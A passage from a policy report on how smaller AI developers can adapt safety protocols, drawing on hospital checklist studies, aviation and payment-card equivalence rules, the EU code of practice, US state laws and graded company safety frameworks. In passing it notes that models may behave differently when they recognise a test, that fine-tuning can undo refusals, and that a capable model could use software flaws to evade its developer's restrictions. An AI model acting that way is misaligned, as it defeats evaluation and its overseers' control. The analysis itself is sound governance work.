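This is nearly three times what Ontario had. The study did not have enough data to show whether the fall was real, but if it was, about 60 lives were saved in three months.

The checklist likely does some good, and more where teams use it in earnest, but Gawande is wrong that the benefit is large. It is likely much smaller than the results from the first eight hospitals suggested. A developer comparing an adapted AI protocol with the original faces the same statistical problem. If it finds no significant difference, the two protocols may be equally safe, or the developer may have run too few tests to detect one.

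### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Intensive care units often put a catheter into a large vein near the heart, which can let bacteria into the blood. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006), Pronovost, Needham and colleagues worked with 103 units, mostly in Michigan, to get staff to do five things: wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the skin with chlorhexidine (a disinfectant), avoid the groin where possible and remove catheters that were no longer needed. Each unit had a checklist and a cart with the supplies, and staff could stop a colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Infection specialists from outside the unit counted the infections, using a common national definition.

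After 16 to 18 months, the average rate had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). The median rate across units fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Pronovost and colleagues estimated a 66% reduction.

The programme was demanding for hospitals. Leape recalls that chief executives had to sign a letter committing to take part, and that training and preparation took five months. The evidence has gaps. Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no figures from before the programme, though the result held among the units with continuous data. The researchers had no figures from units outside the programme, and couldn't afford to watch whether staff followed the five steps.

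England copied the programme between 2009 and 2011 under the name Matching Michigan. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a paper on the surveillance system that followed, reports that bloodstream infections fell by 60% in adult units, which, taken alone, would mean England had matched Michigan's result.

The English intensive care units joined the programme in four groups, one after another, so those still waiting served as a comparison. *Matching Michigan* (Bion et al., 2013) reported that the adult infection rate fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days. The programme would probably have got the credit if every unit had started on the same day, but units yet to start were improving too, and the decline didn't speed up after training. Infections acquired before patients reached intensive care fell in parallel, although the programme did nothing about those. Bion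 and colleagues concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider improvement in infection control across the health service.

Part of the reason is that staff already knew the recommended steps and widely used them, even in two units outside the programme, according to *Explaining Matching Michigan*. The paper draws on about 910 hours of fieldwork in 19 English units, which is also described in *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*. In 11 units where the programme had little impact, the main or only response to it was to set up a system to count infections. England had also started from about half of Michigan's average infection rate, so it had less to gain.

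The infection counts were unreliable. *What Counts?* (Dixon-Woods et al., 2012) described how units differed in how they applied the definition of a catheter infection, when they sent blood to the laboratory, and which laboratory methods they used. A unit that takes fewer blood samples finds fewer infections, so it can look safer than a more careful unit. The study found little deliberate concealment. Staff were making honest decisions about an ambiguous definition, but the resulting rates weren't comparable between hospitals. England has since set up a standardised national surveillance system.

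AI developers can make the same mistake without knowing it. A firm that puts less effort into elicitation will record fewer dangerous abilities, just as a unit that takes fewer samples records fewer infections. If two firms use the same threshold but measure against it differently, comparing their results is a poor way to tell which model is safer.

### Finding the parts that do the work

Implementation science, the study of how organisations put a proven practice into use, distinguishes a programme's core components, which produce its effect, from its adaptable components, which can vary from place to place. Fidelity is how closely a site delivers the programme as its designers intended.

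Hawe, Shiell and Riley (2004) argued in *Complex Interventions* that researchers should often standardise what a component does instead of what it looks like. For example, a health programme could send every clinic the same information leaflet, or it could require each clinic to inform its patients in a way that suits their language and reading ability. Under the first approach, a clinic could follow the protocol exactly and still fail to inform patients who can't read.

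It is hard to find out which components are core. Designers usually start with a theory of how the programme works, then test it by varying the parts. Michigan's five procedures have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. In a factorial trial, researchers would assign units to these combinations at random, then compare all the units that used chlorhexidine with all those that didn't, and do the same for each other procedure. Every unit would contribute to all five comparisons. Pronovost and colleagues didn't separate the components because they wanted the largest improvement they could get. A factorial trial would also have been hard to run, because half the units in the state would have been asked not to wash their hands.

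Comparing sites can be an easier way to look for a protocol's core components. In one of the poorer hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Antibiotics look like a core component there, which fits earlier trials of them. But at one of the richer hospitals, staff were already carrying out all six measured steps for 94% of patients. That figure didn't change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Perhaps the team briefings helped, or perhaps people were more careful during the study, so a hospital in that position wouldn't know which items to keep if it wanted a shorter checklist.

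Ontario's experience provides little evidence on whether hospitals should write their own versions of the surgical safety checklist. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Leape thought hospitals should adapt the checklist to local conditions and train staff to use it. Urbach and colleagues found that the type of checklist made little difference, but only nine of the 92 hospitals that sent in a copy had customised theirs.

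Reviews in other fields support both fidelity and adaptation. *Implementation Matters* (Durlak and DuPre, 2008) drew on more than 500 studies of prevention and health programmes, mostly for young people, and found much larger benefits where staff delivered the programme well. It also noted that programmes often succeeded with about 60% fidelity and that few sites exceeded 80%. *A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions* (Hall et al., 2016) pooled 78 studies and found that therapies adapted to patients' cultures outperformed the unadapted versions by about half a standard deviation.

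These findings are compatible if the adapted therapies kept their core components. Therapists in such studies usually adapt a treatment deliberately and then measure the result, so the findings are better evidence about planned adaptation than about busy sites quietly dropping inconvenient parts. A small AI firm short of money could plan its changes to a safety protocol or just drop the inconvenient parts.

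AI developers have an advantage over hospitals in that they can switch off a single filter, repeat the same attacks on the same model and see what changes, without putting patients at risk. If they published the results, smaller firms would have a much better idea of what they can safely leave out.

### Equivalence in aviation

Hospitals mostly adapted protocols informally, but aviation has a procedure for it. Under American regulations, a manufacturer can get approval for an aircraft that doesn't literally comply with a safety rule if other features make up for the difference. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls this an equivalent level of safety finding.

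The manufacturer first identifies the exact rule its design doesn't meet, then describes the compensating features and explains why they protect people as well as the rule would. The manufacturer and the FAA work through the case in a written issue paper. FAA specialists responsible for the rule review the argument, so the engineers handling that aircraft don't decide alone. If the FAA agrees, it records its reasons in a memorandum and lists the finding in the aircraft's certification documents.

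Exit signs are a simple example. The rules for airliners call for the word "exit" in red letters, but the FAA has accepted green signs with a running figure. The signs are meant to help passengers find the door in an emergency, and a picture may work better than the word for those who don't read English. The picture still has to be bright enough to see through smoke.

The procedure treats replacing a safeguard with an equivalent one separately from waiving the requirement. A manufacturer that can't show equivalence may petition for an exemption, but it must argue openly that the exemption is in the public interest. AI frameworks rarely make this distinction. When a company revises its framework, it can list replaced and abandoned safeguards together.

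Aviation's method depends on a rule precise enough to compare an adaptation against. For example, an engineer can measure how far away a passenger can read a sign. The method can't be applied to a vaguely worded AI framework, which specifies nothing comparable to measure.

### Flexibility for firms that can handle it

The payment card industry has gone further in writing down its objectives. Its security standard, PCI DSS, applies to businesses that handle card data, from banks to small shops. Since version 4, published in 2022, most requirements have come with both a prescribed method and a stated objective. For instance, the prescribed method for passwords is to use at least 12 characters, and the objective is that attackers can't guess them. A business can follow the prescribed method or design its own control, which the standard calls the customised approach.

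A business that takes the customised approach has to:

1. write down what its control does, how it meets the objective and how staff will maintain it;
2. analyse the risk of using that control in place of the prescribed one, have senior management approve the analysis and repeat it at least once a year;
3. test the control and keep evidence that it goes on working;
4. hand all this to an assessor, who works out new tests for the control and carries them out.

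An assessor who helped to design the control can't assess it. A few requirements have no customised option. For example, businesses can't keep a card's security code after the bank has authorised the payment, however well they protect it.

The standard's customised approach is intended for organisations with mature risk management, such as those with a dedicated risk department. Businesses that assess themselves, as many small ones do, can't use it. They can still apply for a compensating control if a genuine technical or business constraint prevents them from following the prescribed method, but they have to show that the substitute is about as strong.

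In effect, this is a list of default steps that firms may depart from, as under the EU code. Applied to AI, it would awkwardly give the most freedom to adapt to firms with the staff to follow the original, while a firm of thirty people would get the fixed list. That is reasonable for a shop, because someone has written a list that suits shops, but no comparable list exists yet for a small open-weight developer. Small AI developers would need either lists written for their circumstances or an assessor they could share.

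### Where the comparison with AI fails

Ontario's hospitals had roughly 700 deaths to count in each three-month period. AI developers have no such count for the harms their frameworks mainly address. Nobody has recorded a pandemic started with a model's help, and a developer can't wait for several such pandemics to find out whether its adapted protocol works.

A clean record is very weak evidence about the risk of such rare events. If no catastrophe has happened in *n* independent model-years (one model in use for one year), the 95% upper limit on the annual risk is about 3/*n*. Confirming the sample safety case's illustrative limit of one in ten million would therefore take about 30 million model-years without a catastrophe. By then the models, their users and the available safeguards would have changed.

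Aviation disasters are also rare, but the industry has millions of flights a year and a long history of investigating crashes, so engineers know which faults tend to come before an accident and can count them. AI developers can count successful attacks on a filter, or cases where a model gets around a restriction, but they know much less about how such failures relate to a catastrophe. If an adapted filter lets through half as many dangerous answers, the risk of a biological attack might halve, or it might hardly change if one good answer is enough.

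Unlike the bacteria that cause catheter infections, attackers may read a developer's published framework and look for gaps, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A safeguard that worked last year can therefore fail even if nobody has changed it. Payment security also faces attackers who look for gaps in published rules, which is one reason its standard requires businesses to keep testing any substitute safeguards they use. But banks can see fraud from stolen cards within days, so the payment industry learns about its mistakes far sooner than AI developers do.

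Developers can still borrow the hospitals' methods for failures that happen often. Suppose twelve small firms want to replace an expensive monitoring system with a cheaper one. They could switch in four groups, a few months apart, while one outside team attacks all twelve systems in the same way and counts its successes. Results from the firms still waiting would show whether attacks were getting easier or harder for everyone, and using one team would avoid the problem in England, where units counted differently. The trial could show whether the cheaper system misses more attacks, but it couldn't measure the risk of a catastrophe.

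## What rules allow developers to adapt

A developer with good evidence for a substitute safeguard may still need a regulator to accept it. The most detailed rules on this are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, mostly separates what a developer has to achieve from how it does so, and includes an equivalence check for new models. Laws passed in California, New York and Illinois instead leave developers largely free to write their own protocols, but let the state fine large developers that don't follow them.

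### Where the European drafters drew the line

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable general-purpose models on the European market. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the duties. The European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

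The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. In a statement accompanying the chapter, the drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or narrow the duties in some other way. Otherwise, rules meant for a few large laboratories will also apply to much smaller firms. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may shape what people expect of AI developers worldwide.

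| Part | What every signatory has to do | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattack; harmful manipulation | Which further risks it adds after its own search |
| Thresholds | Define measurable tiers of capability, including one the model hasn't reached, and leave a safety margin | Where each tier lies and how wide the margin is |
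| Elicitation | Match the skill of likely attackers and the tools the model will have in use | The techniques |
| Outside evaluation | Search early for qualified evaluators, unless the model passes the equivalence check | Go without them if the search fails, and count the added uncertainty |
| Safeguards | Use safeguards that hold up against people trying to break them | Which safeguards |
| Weight security | Protect the weights against insiders and capable criminal groups, unless an open-weight model is more capable | Any listed measure, if a substitute achieves the same objective |
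| Release | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Whether to restrict, delay or withdraw a model that fails |
| Reporting | Give the regulator a safety report | The level of detail, for small firms |

Most of these rows specify a result and let the developer choose the method. In elicitation, for example, a small firm can't cite its budget to justify light testing, because the chapter sets the standard by what an attacker could do with the model, and an attacker's budget doesn't depend on the developer's.

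Firms can meet the requirement for measurable tiers and still set different thresholds for unacceptable harm. Suppose one firm draws its top biology tier at a model that gives a novice any meaningful help, and another draws it at a model that guides a novice through every step. Both tiers are measurable, but the second firm could release a model that the first would have to hold back. Each firm has to justify its tiers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The threshold for unacceptable harm ought to be fixed, but under this arrangement it depends on officials recognising a lax tier and objecting to it. The drafters wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

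The standard also rises over time. Evaluations have to be at least "state of the art", which the chapter defines as going beyond best practice. If the leading laboratories find a better way to bring out dangerous abilities, a small firm may have to adopt it even if its own model hasn't changed. A firm can use a simpler method if it conclusively rules out the risk, which should help firms with weak models.

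Open-weight developers have less room to adapt. The chapter requires them to take their release method into account, and their safeguards have to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. Since a small amount of fine-tuning can undo refusal training, a developer that plans to publish its weights can hardly rely on refusals. It would have to show that the model is acceptable without them, perhaps because the developer kept the dangerous material out of the training data. Monitoring is easier to adapt. A developer that can't see users' requests can watch public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse. Publishing the weights can also count as giving outside researchers access.

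### Replacing a security measure

The security rules go furthest in separating objectives from measures. An appendix to the European Commission's chapter lists objectives, such as preventing unauthorised access to the developer's network, each with measures that achieve it. A developer may replace a measure that doesn't suit its organisation or infrastructure, but only with one that achieves the same objective. The developer explains how the replacement achieves it in its Model Report, the safety document it gives to the AI Office.

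The measures for network access include a separate guest network and strong protection for wireless connections. A firm of thirty people who all work from home has no office network to protect. It could instead give them locked-down laptops with physical security keys, and let only those laptops reach the servers that hold the weights. The measures also include a background check on anyone who might get access to the weights. In a country whose law limits such checks, a developer could instead keep new employees away from the weights for a long probation period and require two people to approve each access after that.

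Substitutes also have to serve an overall goal no lower than a stated minimum. The chapter requires protection against insiders and against an outside group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The group has its own attack infrastructure but starts with no access to the developer. Any test of this protection has to be as demanding as the attack. If three consultants fail to break in after two weeks, that shows little about what ten professionals could do in several months.

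Unlike the payment card standard, the EU chapter lets a firm of any size replace a measure, with a written justification instead of an assessor's tests. It lists regular outside security reviews only for firms whose own expertise is inadequate, and a firm that knows little about security may not realise it is one of them. An independent test of each important substitute would close this gap and cost a small firm much less than a secure building.

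### What small firms can leave out

The chapter mainly reduces paperwork and management requirements for small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees under EU law, and for "small mid-caps", the next size up. These firms may make their Model Reports less detailed, as far as their size and capacity require. One board member can oversee risk instead of a committee, and the board can review the firm's safety work itself instead of relying on an internal audit department. These firms can also contact the AI Office, which may help them with outside evaluation.

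None of this lowers the thresholds or shortens the tests. The chapter also gives small firms no extra time to report a serious incident. If a model leads to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, its developer has two days after learning of the model's involvement to send a first report. That report covers basic facts, such as what happened and which model was involved, so a small firm doesn't need to finish a full investigation first.

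A developer uses its Model Report to explain its tiers, safety margins and any substitute security measures. If a small firm shortens those explanations, the AI Office loses the evidence it needs to judge whether the firm has adapted its protocol or weakened it. A better rule would let small firms shorten everything in the report except the justification for what they changed.

The relaxed management rules for small firms have a similar weakness. In the chapter's standard arrangement for large companies, the executive in charge of monitoring risk must not also run research or product development. The version for small firms still requires one executive to monitor risk, but doesn't repeat this ban. In a firm of thirty people, that executive could be the head of product, who wants the model released on time. Such a firm may not be able to spare a full-time risk executive, but it could give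 the job to the finance director.

Firms of any size can go without outside evaluators if they can't find qualified ones. They must start looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and explain the failed search in the Model Report. They must also account for the missing evidence when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

A firm without outside evaluators should have to meet a stricter limit, because the extra caution makes up for the missing test. For example, suppose a model is dangerous if it scores 60 or more on some test. The firm's own team measures 48 and adds a margin of 8, so the model passes at 56. But if outside testers have typically got 5 points more out of similar models than in-house teams have, the firm should add those 5 points too. The total is then 61, so the firm can't release the model on this evidence.

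The chapter doesn't say how much uncertainty to add, so a firm could add half a point and release the model. It also sets no minimum fee for evaluators, and a firm that offers very little may get no replies. The AI Office could address both problems by publishing typical gaps between in-house and outside results and keeping a list of evaluators willing to work for small firms.

Small firms can at least get free help with drafting. METR (2025) has published an example framework under the Code that anyone may copy. It mixes sample wording with blank sections, and METR doesn't necessarily regard it as ideal.

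### Comparing a new model with an old one

Developers often make modest changes to a model that has already had a full assessment, and repeating every step each time would waste money. The European Commission's chapter therefore includes a "similarly safe or safer" test, in which a developer compares the new model with a safe reference model, separately for each risk.

The reference model has to meet three requirements:

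1. It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has since passed a full assessment and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
2. The developer knows enough about it. The chapter assumes this for the developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would take, including the weights.
3. There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

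The requirement to know the reference model well favours established laboratories. A start-up with its first model has no older one to use, and downloading someone else's weights may not be enough, because they often come without the training data and test records. The July 2025 date is also lenient, since a model from before then may never have had a full assessment. But the developer and its users have had time to discover that model's faults, and it is probably weaker than recent ones.

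The new model must also meet three conditions. It must not open a materially different route to the harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on short benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, though the developer may ignore a minor increase that adds no material risk. And the developer must know of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk in a material way.

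Suppose a small firm's model, Tern 1, passed a full assessment last year. The firm then trains it further to find flaws in its customers' software and calls the result Tern 2. Both models can use the same tools.

| Condition | Biological risk | Cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
| No new route to harm | Met: the danger is still a novice who asks for laboratory advice | Not met: Tern 1 could explain known flaws, but Tern 2 finds new ones by itself |
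| Scores no higher | Met: general ability goes from 68% to 67%, biology from 55% to 54% | Not met: finding software flaws goes from 24% to 41% |
| No known difference that adds risk | Met: attackers get past each model's refusals equally often | Not met: the firm trained Tern 2 for exactly this skill |

Tern 2 passes for biological risk but fails for cyber risk, where missing any one of the conditions would have been enough to fail. The firm therefore needs outside evaluators to test Tern 2 on cyberattacks but not on biology. It also has to apply the same conditions to manipulation and loss of control. Tern 2 may well fail on loss of control, because a model that is good at finding flaws could use them to get around its developer's restrictions.

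Even the pass on biology depends on which benchmarks the firm treats as measures of general ability. If it includes a programming test, Tern 2's score on that test will probably rise by more than a minor increase, and Tern 2 would then fail for biology as well. Counting programming is stricter, but it makes some sense, since a model that programs better might also run biological design software better. A regulator could settle this by naming the general benchmarks in advance, so that firms can't choose them after seeing the results.

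The scores also contain chance error. Suppose each model answered 200 different biology questions. The standard error of the difference between 55% and 54% is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 200 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 200) ≈ 0.050

or 5 percentage points. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is therefore about −1 + 1.645 × 5 ≈ 7 points, so Tern 2 could really be 7 points better at biology. If the firm thinks that an increase of more than 2 points would matter, it needs about 1,500 questions for each model to rule that out with the same scores. It can reduce this to about 600 by giving both models the same questions, provided they differ on no more than a fifth of them. The chapter requires a "sufficiently wide" margin for measurement error but gives no figure.

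A developer whose model passes still has to run its own evaluations and explain the comparison in its Model Report. If the model passes for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the updated report it would otherwise send the AI Office every six months for its most capable models.

### When the old model turns out to be unsafe

A reference model can lose its status. If researchers discover a way of prompting Tern 1 that makes it much more useful to someone building a biological weapon, the firm can no longer treat Tern 1 as safe for biological risk, or use the comparison with it to justify treating Tern 2 as safe. Under the chapter, the firm then has six months to find another reference model or to carry out everything it skipped, including the outside evaluation.

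The same prompts probably work on Tern 2, since the firm argued that the two models were alike, so six months is a long time to wait. But during those months, other parts of the chapter still require the firm to update its Model Report within a reasonable time once its safety argument is in serious doubt, and to restrict or withdraw a model whose risk is no longer acceptable. The firm should try the prompts on Tern 2 the same day. The six months are meant to give it time to find and brief outside evaluators.

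Small increases could also add up over several models. If each model after Tern 2 scores a point higher than the one before it, Tern 10 will be 8 points ahead of Tern 2. The chapter doesn't clearly prevent a firm from using each model as the reference for the next. A firm can avoid the problem by always comparing a new model with the last one that outsiders fully evaluated.

### Whether weak models need protection from thieves

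The European Commission's chapter exempts a model from all its security duties if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. Money spent on guarding such a model does little for public safety, because a thief who stole it would gain nothing he couldn't download for free. The exemption helps small firms most, because their models are usually behind the best open ones. It also covers more models over time. If open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, a closed model released today may well be exempt in a year.

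Stolen weights may come from an internal version without safeguards, but this matters little because attackers can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. A more serious problem is that a model can be weaker overall but stronger in one dangerous area. If a firm trains a modest model on a pharmaceutical client's unpublished data about viruses, the best open-weight model could beat it at mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but not at virology. The chapter refers to the model's capabilities in general and doesn't explicitly require a comparison for each risk. It does direct signatories to interpret every measure by its purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk, so a firm acting in good faith wouldn't claim the exemption here, though a less careful one might.

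The exemption also removes security duties that address threats other than theft, such as checking training data for tampering and protecting against sabotage by insiders. A free open-weight alternative doesn't help customers if a disgruntled employee has put a hidden fault in the model they use. Other cybersecurity laws and ordinary business sense may lead the firm to keep these protections, and sabotage of a weak model is less likely to cause a catastrophe. But the argument for the exemption applies only to theft, and only if the open-weight model is at least as capable in each dangerous area. If the exemption had those two limits, it would be a good example of adaptation, because it would remove security measures only where their objective no longer applies.

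### Size thresholds in three American states

The American laws assign duties based on computing power and revenue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

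New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by a computing threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, amendments replaced this with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amendments in March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315, which has the same two thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois details in the table come from the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

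| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for safety frameworks |
| Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
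| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes New York's 72-hour rule and its exemption for academic research. Of the three states, only Illinois requires large developers to have a yearly outside audit.

Under SB 53, all frontier developers have to publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering facts such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. They also have to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. Only large developers have to write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and tell the state about risks from using their models internally. The section that sets fines for breaking these rules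 also applies only to large developers, so a small developer that ignores its reporting duties faces no fine under it.

These thresholds miss some important developers. A start-up that has raised $2 billion from investors but sold nothing doesn't count as large, even if its model is among the most capable in the world. Neither does an open-weight developer that gives its models away and earns little. A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model seems to escape the rules entirely, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power the firm itself has used. But revenue is a practical measure, because outsiders can often check it and a developer knows at the start of each year which rules apply.

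California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need further laws. From 2027, a state department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year. The computing threshold will probably need attention first. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above 10²⁶ operations will grow from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The firm also notes that the laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based.

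Even for large developers, California's SB 53 fixes very little about the protocol itself. A framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, weight security and third-party assessment, but the company decides what to do about each. It can weaken a safeguard or lower an objective as long as it publishes the change with a justification within 30 days. For example, a large developer could make its promise to pause depend on what its competitors do and still comply if it published its reasons. The EU chapter would still require it to hold back a model whose risk is unacceptable, although the developer has a large say in what "unacceptable" means.

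The American laws are more precise on that one point. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law counts only certain causes, such as weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. European regulators could adopt a similar figure as a common upper limit for the tiers that developers set themselves. Developers would still have to estimate how likely their models are to cause such an event, which nobody can yet do reliably.

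The laws also differ on what counts as an incident, which can matter more than the deadline for reporting it. If someone steals a model's weights and nobody has been hurt yet, the European Commission's chapter gives the developer five days to report the theft. California counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the developer might not have to report it to the state. A company that adapts its incident procedure to California alone would therefore not warn the authorities while they could still respond to the theft.

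California can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. The Illinois Senate's version extends this option to the entire act, but only if the federal rules also require comparable risk management and independent audits. Federal rules that required fast incident reports but no audits therefore wouldn't qualify.

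## What published safety frameworks keep and what they change

The American state laws let each company decide most of its framework's content. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, and the differences between them show what developers choose to keep, drop and reword.

Two organisations have compared all twelve frameworks. METR listed nine common elements and recorded which companies include each one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research group SaferAI, grades how fully each company covers a much longer list of subjects.

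### Nine elements and 65 criteria

SaferAI based its 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. One criterion is whether the company says how much harm it is willing to accept from each risk. A framework gets 0% for a subject it never mentions, 50% for a decent account with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase like "we may consider".

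| Developer | Elements METR found, out of nine | Missing elements | SaferAI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | None | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | None | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | None | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | None | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | None | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | None | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | Halting development | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | Halting development, elicitation, timing of evaluations | 16% |
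| NVIDIA | 5 | Thresholds, halting deployment, elicitation, timing of evaluations | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | Halting deployment, elicitation | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, elicitation | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | Thresholds, halting deployment, halting development, elicitation, timing of evaluations | 8% |

Six companies include all nine elements that METR checked for, but SaferAI, which graded how much each element committed the company to, gave them scores from 18% to 34%. For example, G42 and Google DeepMind both have conditions for halting development, but SaferAI gave neither more than 25% for a clear and binding commitment to halt.

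The median score is 18%. A company that copied the best published passage on each criterion would score 54%. The gap is largest in governance, where the best passages would score 75% and the median is 20%, and smallest in risk analysis, where the figures are 39% and 17%. Because the four groups of criteria count equally, a typical company that copied only the best governance passages would gain (75 − 20) / 4 ≈ 14 points, raising its score from 18% to about 32%, just behind OpenAI's.

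This helps small firms, because improving governance takes fewer rare specialists than improving biology tests. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive is 0%, and seven of the twelve companies score 0% on internal audit. A firm of thirty people could appoint a risk executive this month. But 54% is a grade for a document, measured against an ideal that other industries took decades to reach, so it doesn't mean the company would be three times as safe.

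The ranking also depends on who does the grading. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than companies' frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. SaferAI marked Google DeepMind down for relying on discretionary wording, so a company that hedges honestly can score lower than one that makes bold promises. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

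Some of the documents have since changed. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy, the version SaferAI graded. The second version of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control to the cyber, chemical and biological risks covered in the first.

### Gaps that a copied framework would inherit

A developer that copies a leading laboratory's safety framework also copies its gaps. Most companies watch for two to four known dangers, and none scores above 10% for having a way to discover new ones. These gaps matter more to the developer copying the framework, because the laboratory chose its list with its own models and users in mind. A firm that puts an AI agent in charge of a country's hospital bookings may create dangers that the laboratory had no reason to consider.

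Companies also set different limits on acceptable harm. xAI's limit is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, close to the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. OpenAI's is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company with a higher limit could still be as strict if it accepted only a very low probability of reaching it, but SaferAI found no company that states its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. The limit should be fixed across companies, but these two differ at least tenfold in deaths and a hundredfold in money.

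Limits on how often safeguards may fail are just as scarce. SaferAI scored no company above 10% for setting measurable limits. xAI seems to come closest to setting them. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI aims for its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

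Outsiders can check these limits, but the limits are lenient. If the model answers 5% of restricted questions and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 of them has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A model that lies in 49% of the MASK cases also passes. A smaller developer that wanted a measurable limit could copy the form of xAI's rule, but it should base its own number on the harm a single dangerous answer could cause.

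xAI had specific capability thresholds in an earlier draft and removed them from the version it published in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released that July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Whatever xAI's reasons were, removing a threshold once a model has passed it defeats the purpose of having one.

Safeguards against loss of control are the least developed of those SaferAI graded. The median score for showing that a model wouldn't act against its developer is 6%, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for this risk exploratory. Small developers have no finished method to scale down, so they have to limit what their models can access, for example by keeping an agent out of the systems that monitor it.

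### What smaller and non-American developers changed

The median score is 10.5% across Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models; Naver, a South Korean internet company; G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates; and Cohere, a Canadian firm that sells models to businesses. The median for the other eight companies is 19%. G42 is the exception to the low scores in its group, so a company can write a relatively full framework even with a smaller budget and a headquarters outside America.

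Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA all leave out a commitment to full elicitation. Elicitation is easy to drop because it takes skilled people and a lot of computing time, and a test still produces a score without it. If a firm skips elicitation, its thresholds no longer protect anyone, even if the firm copied them word for word from OpenAI.

Naver, a smaller company, promises more on evaluation timing than most large companies do. It evaluates its models every three months, or when performance increases sixfold, and SaferAI gave this schedule 90%. Only Anthropic scored higher, with a schedule based on both time and computing power, while seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Naver's three-month interval is half the one in METR's template for less advanced models.

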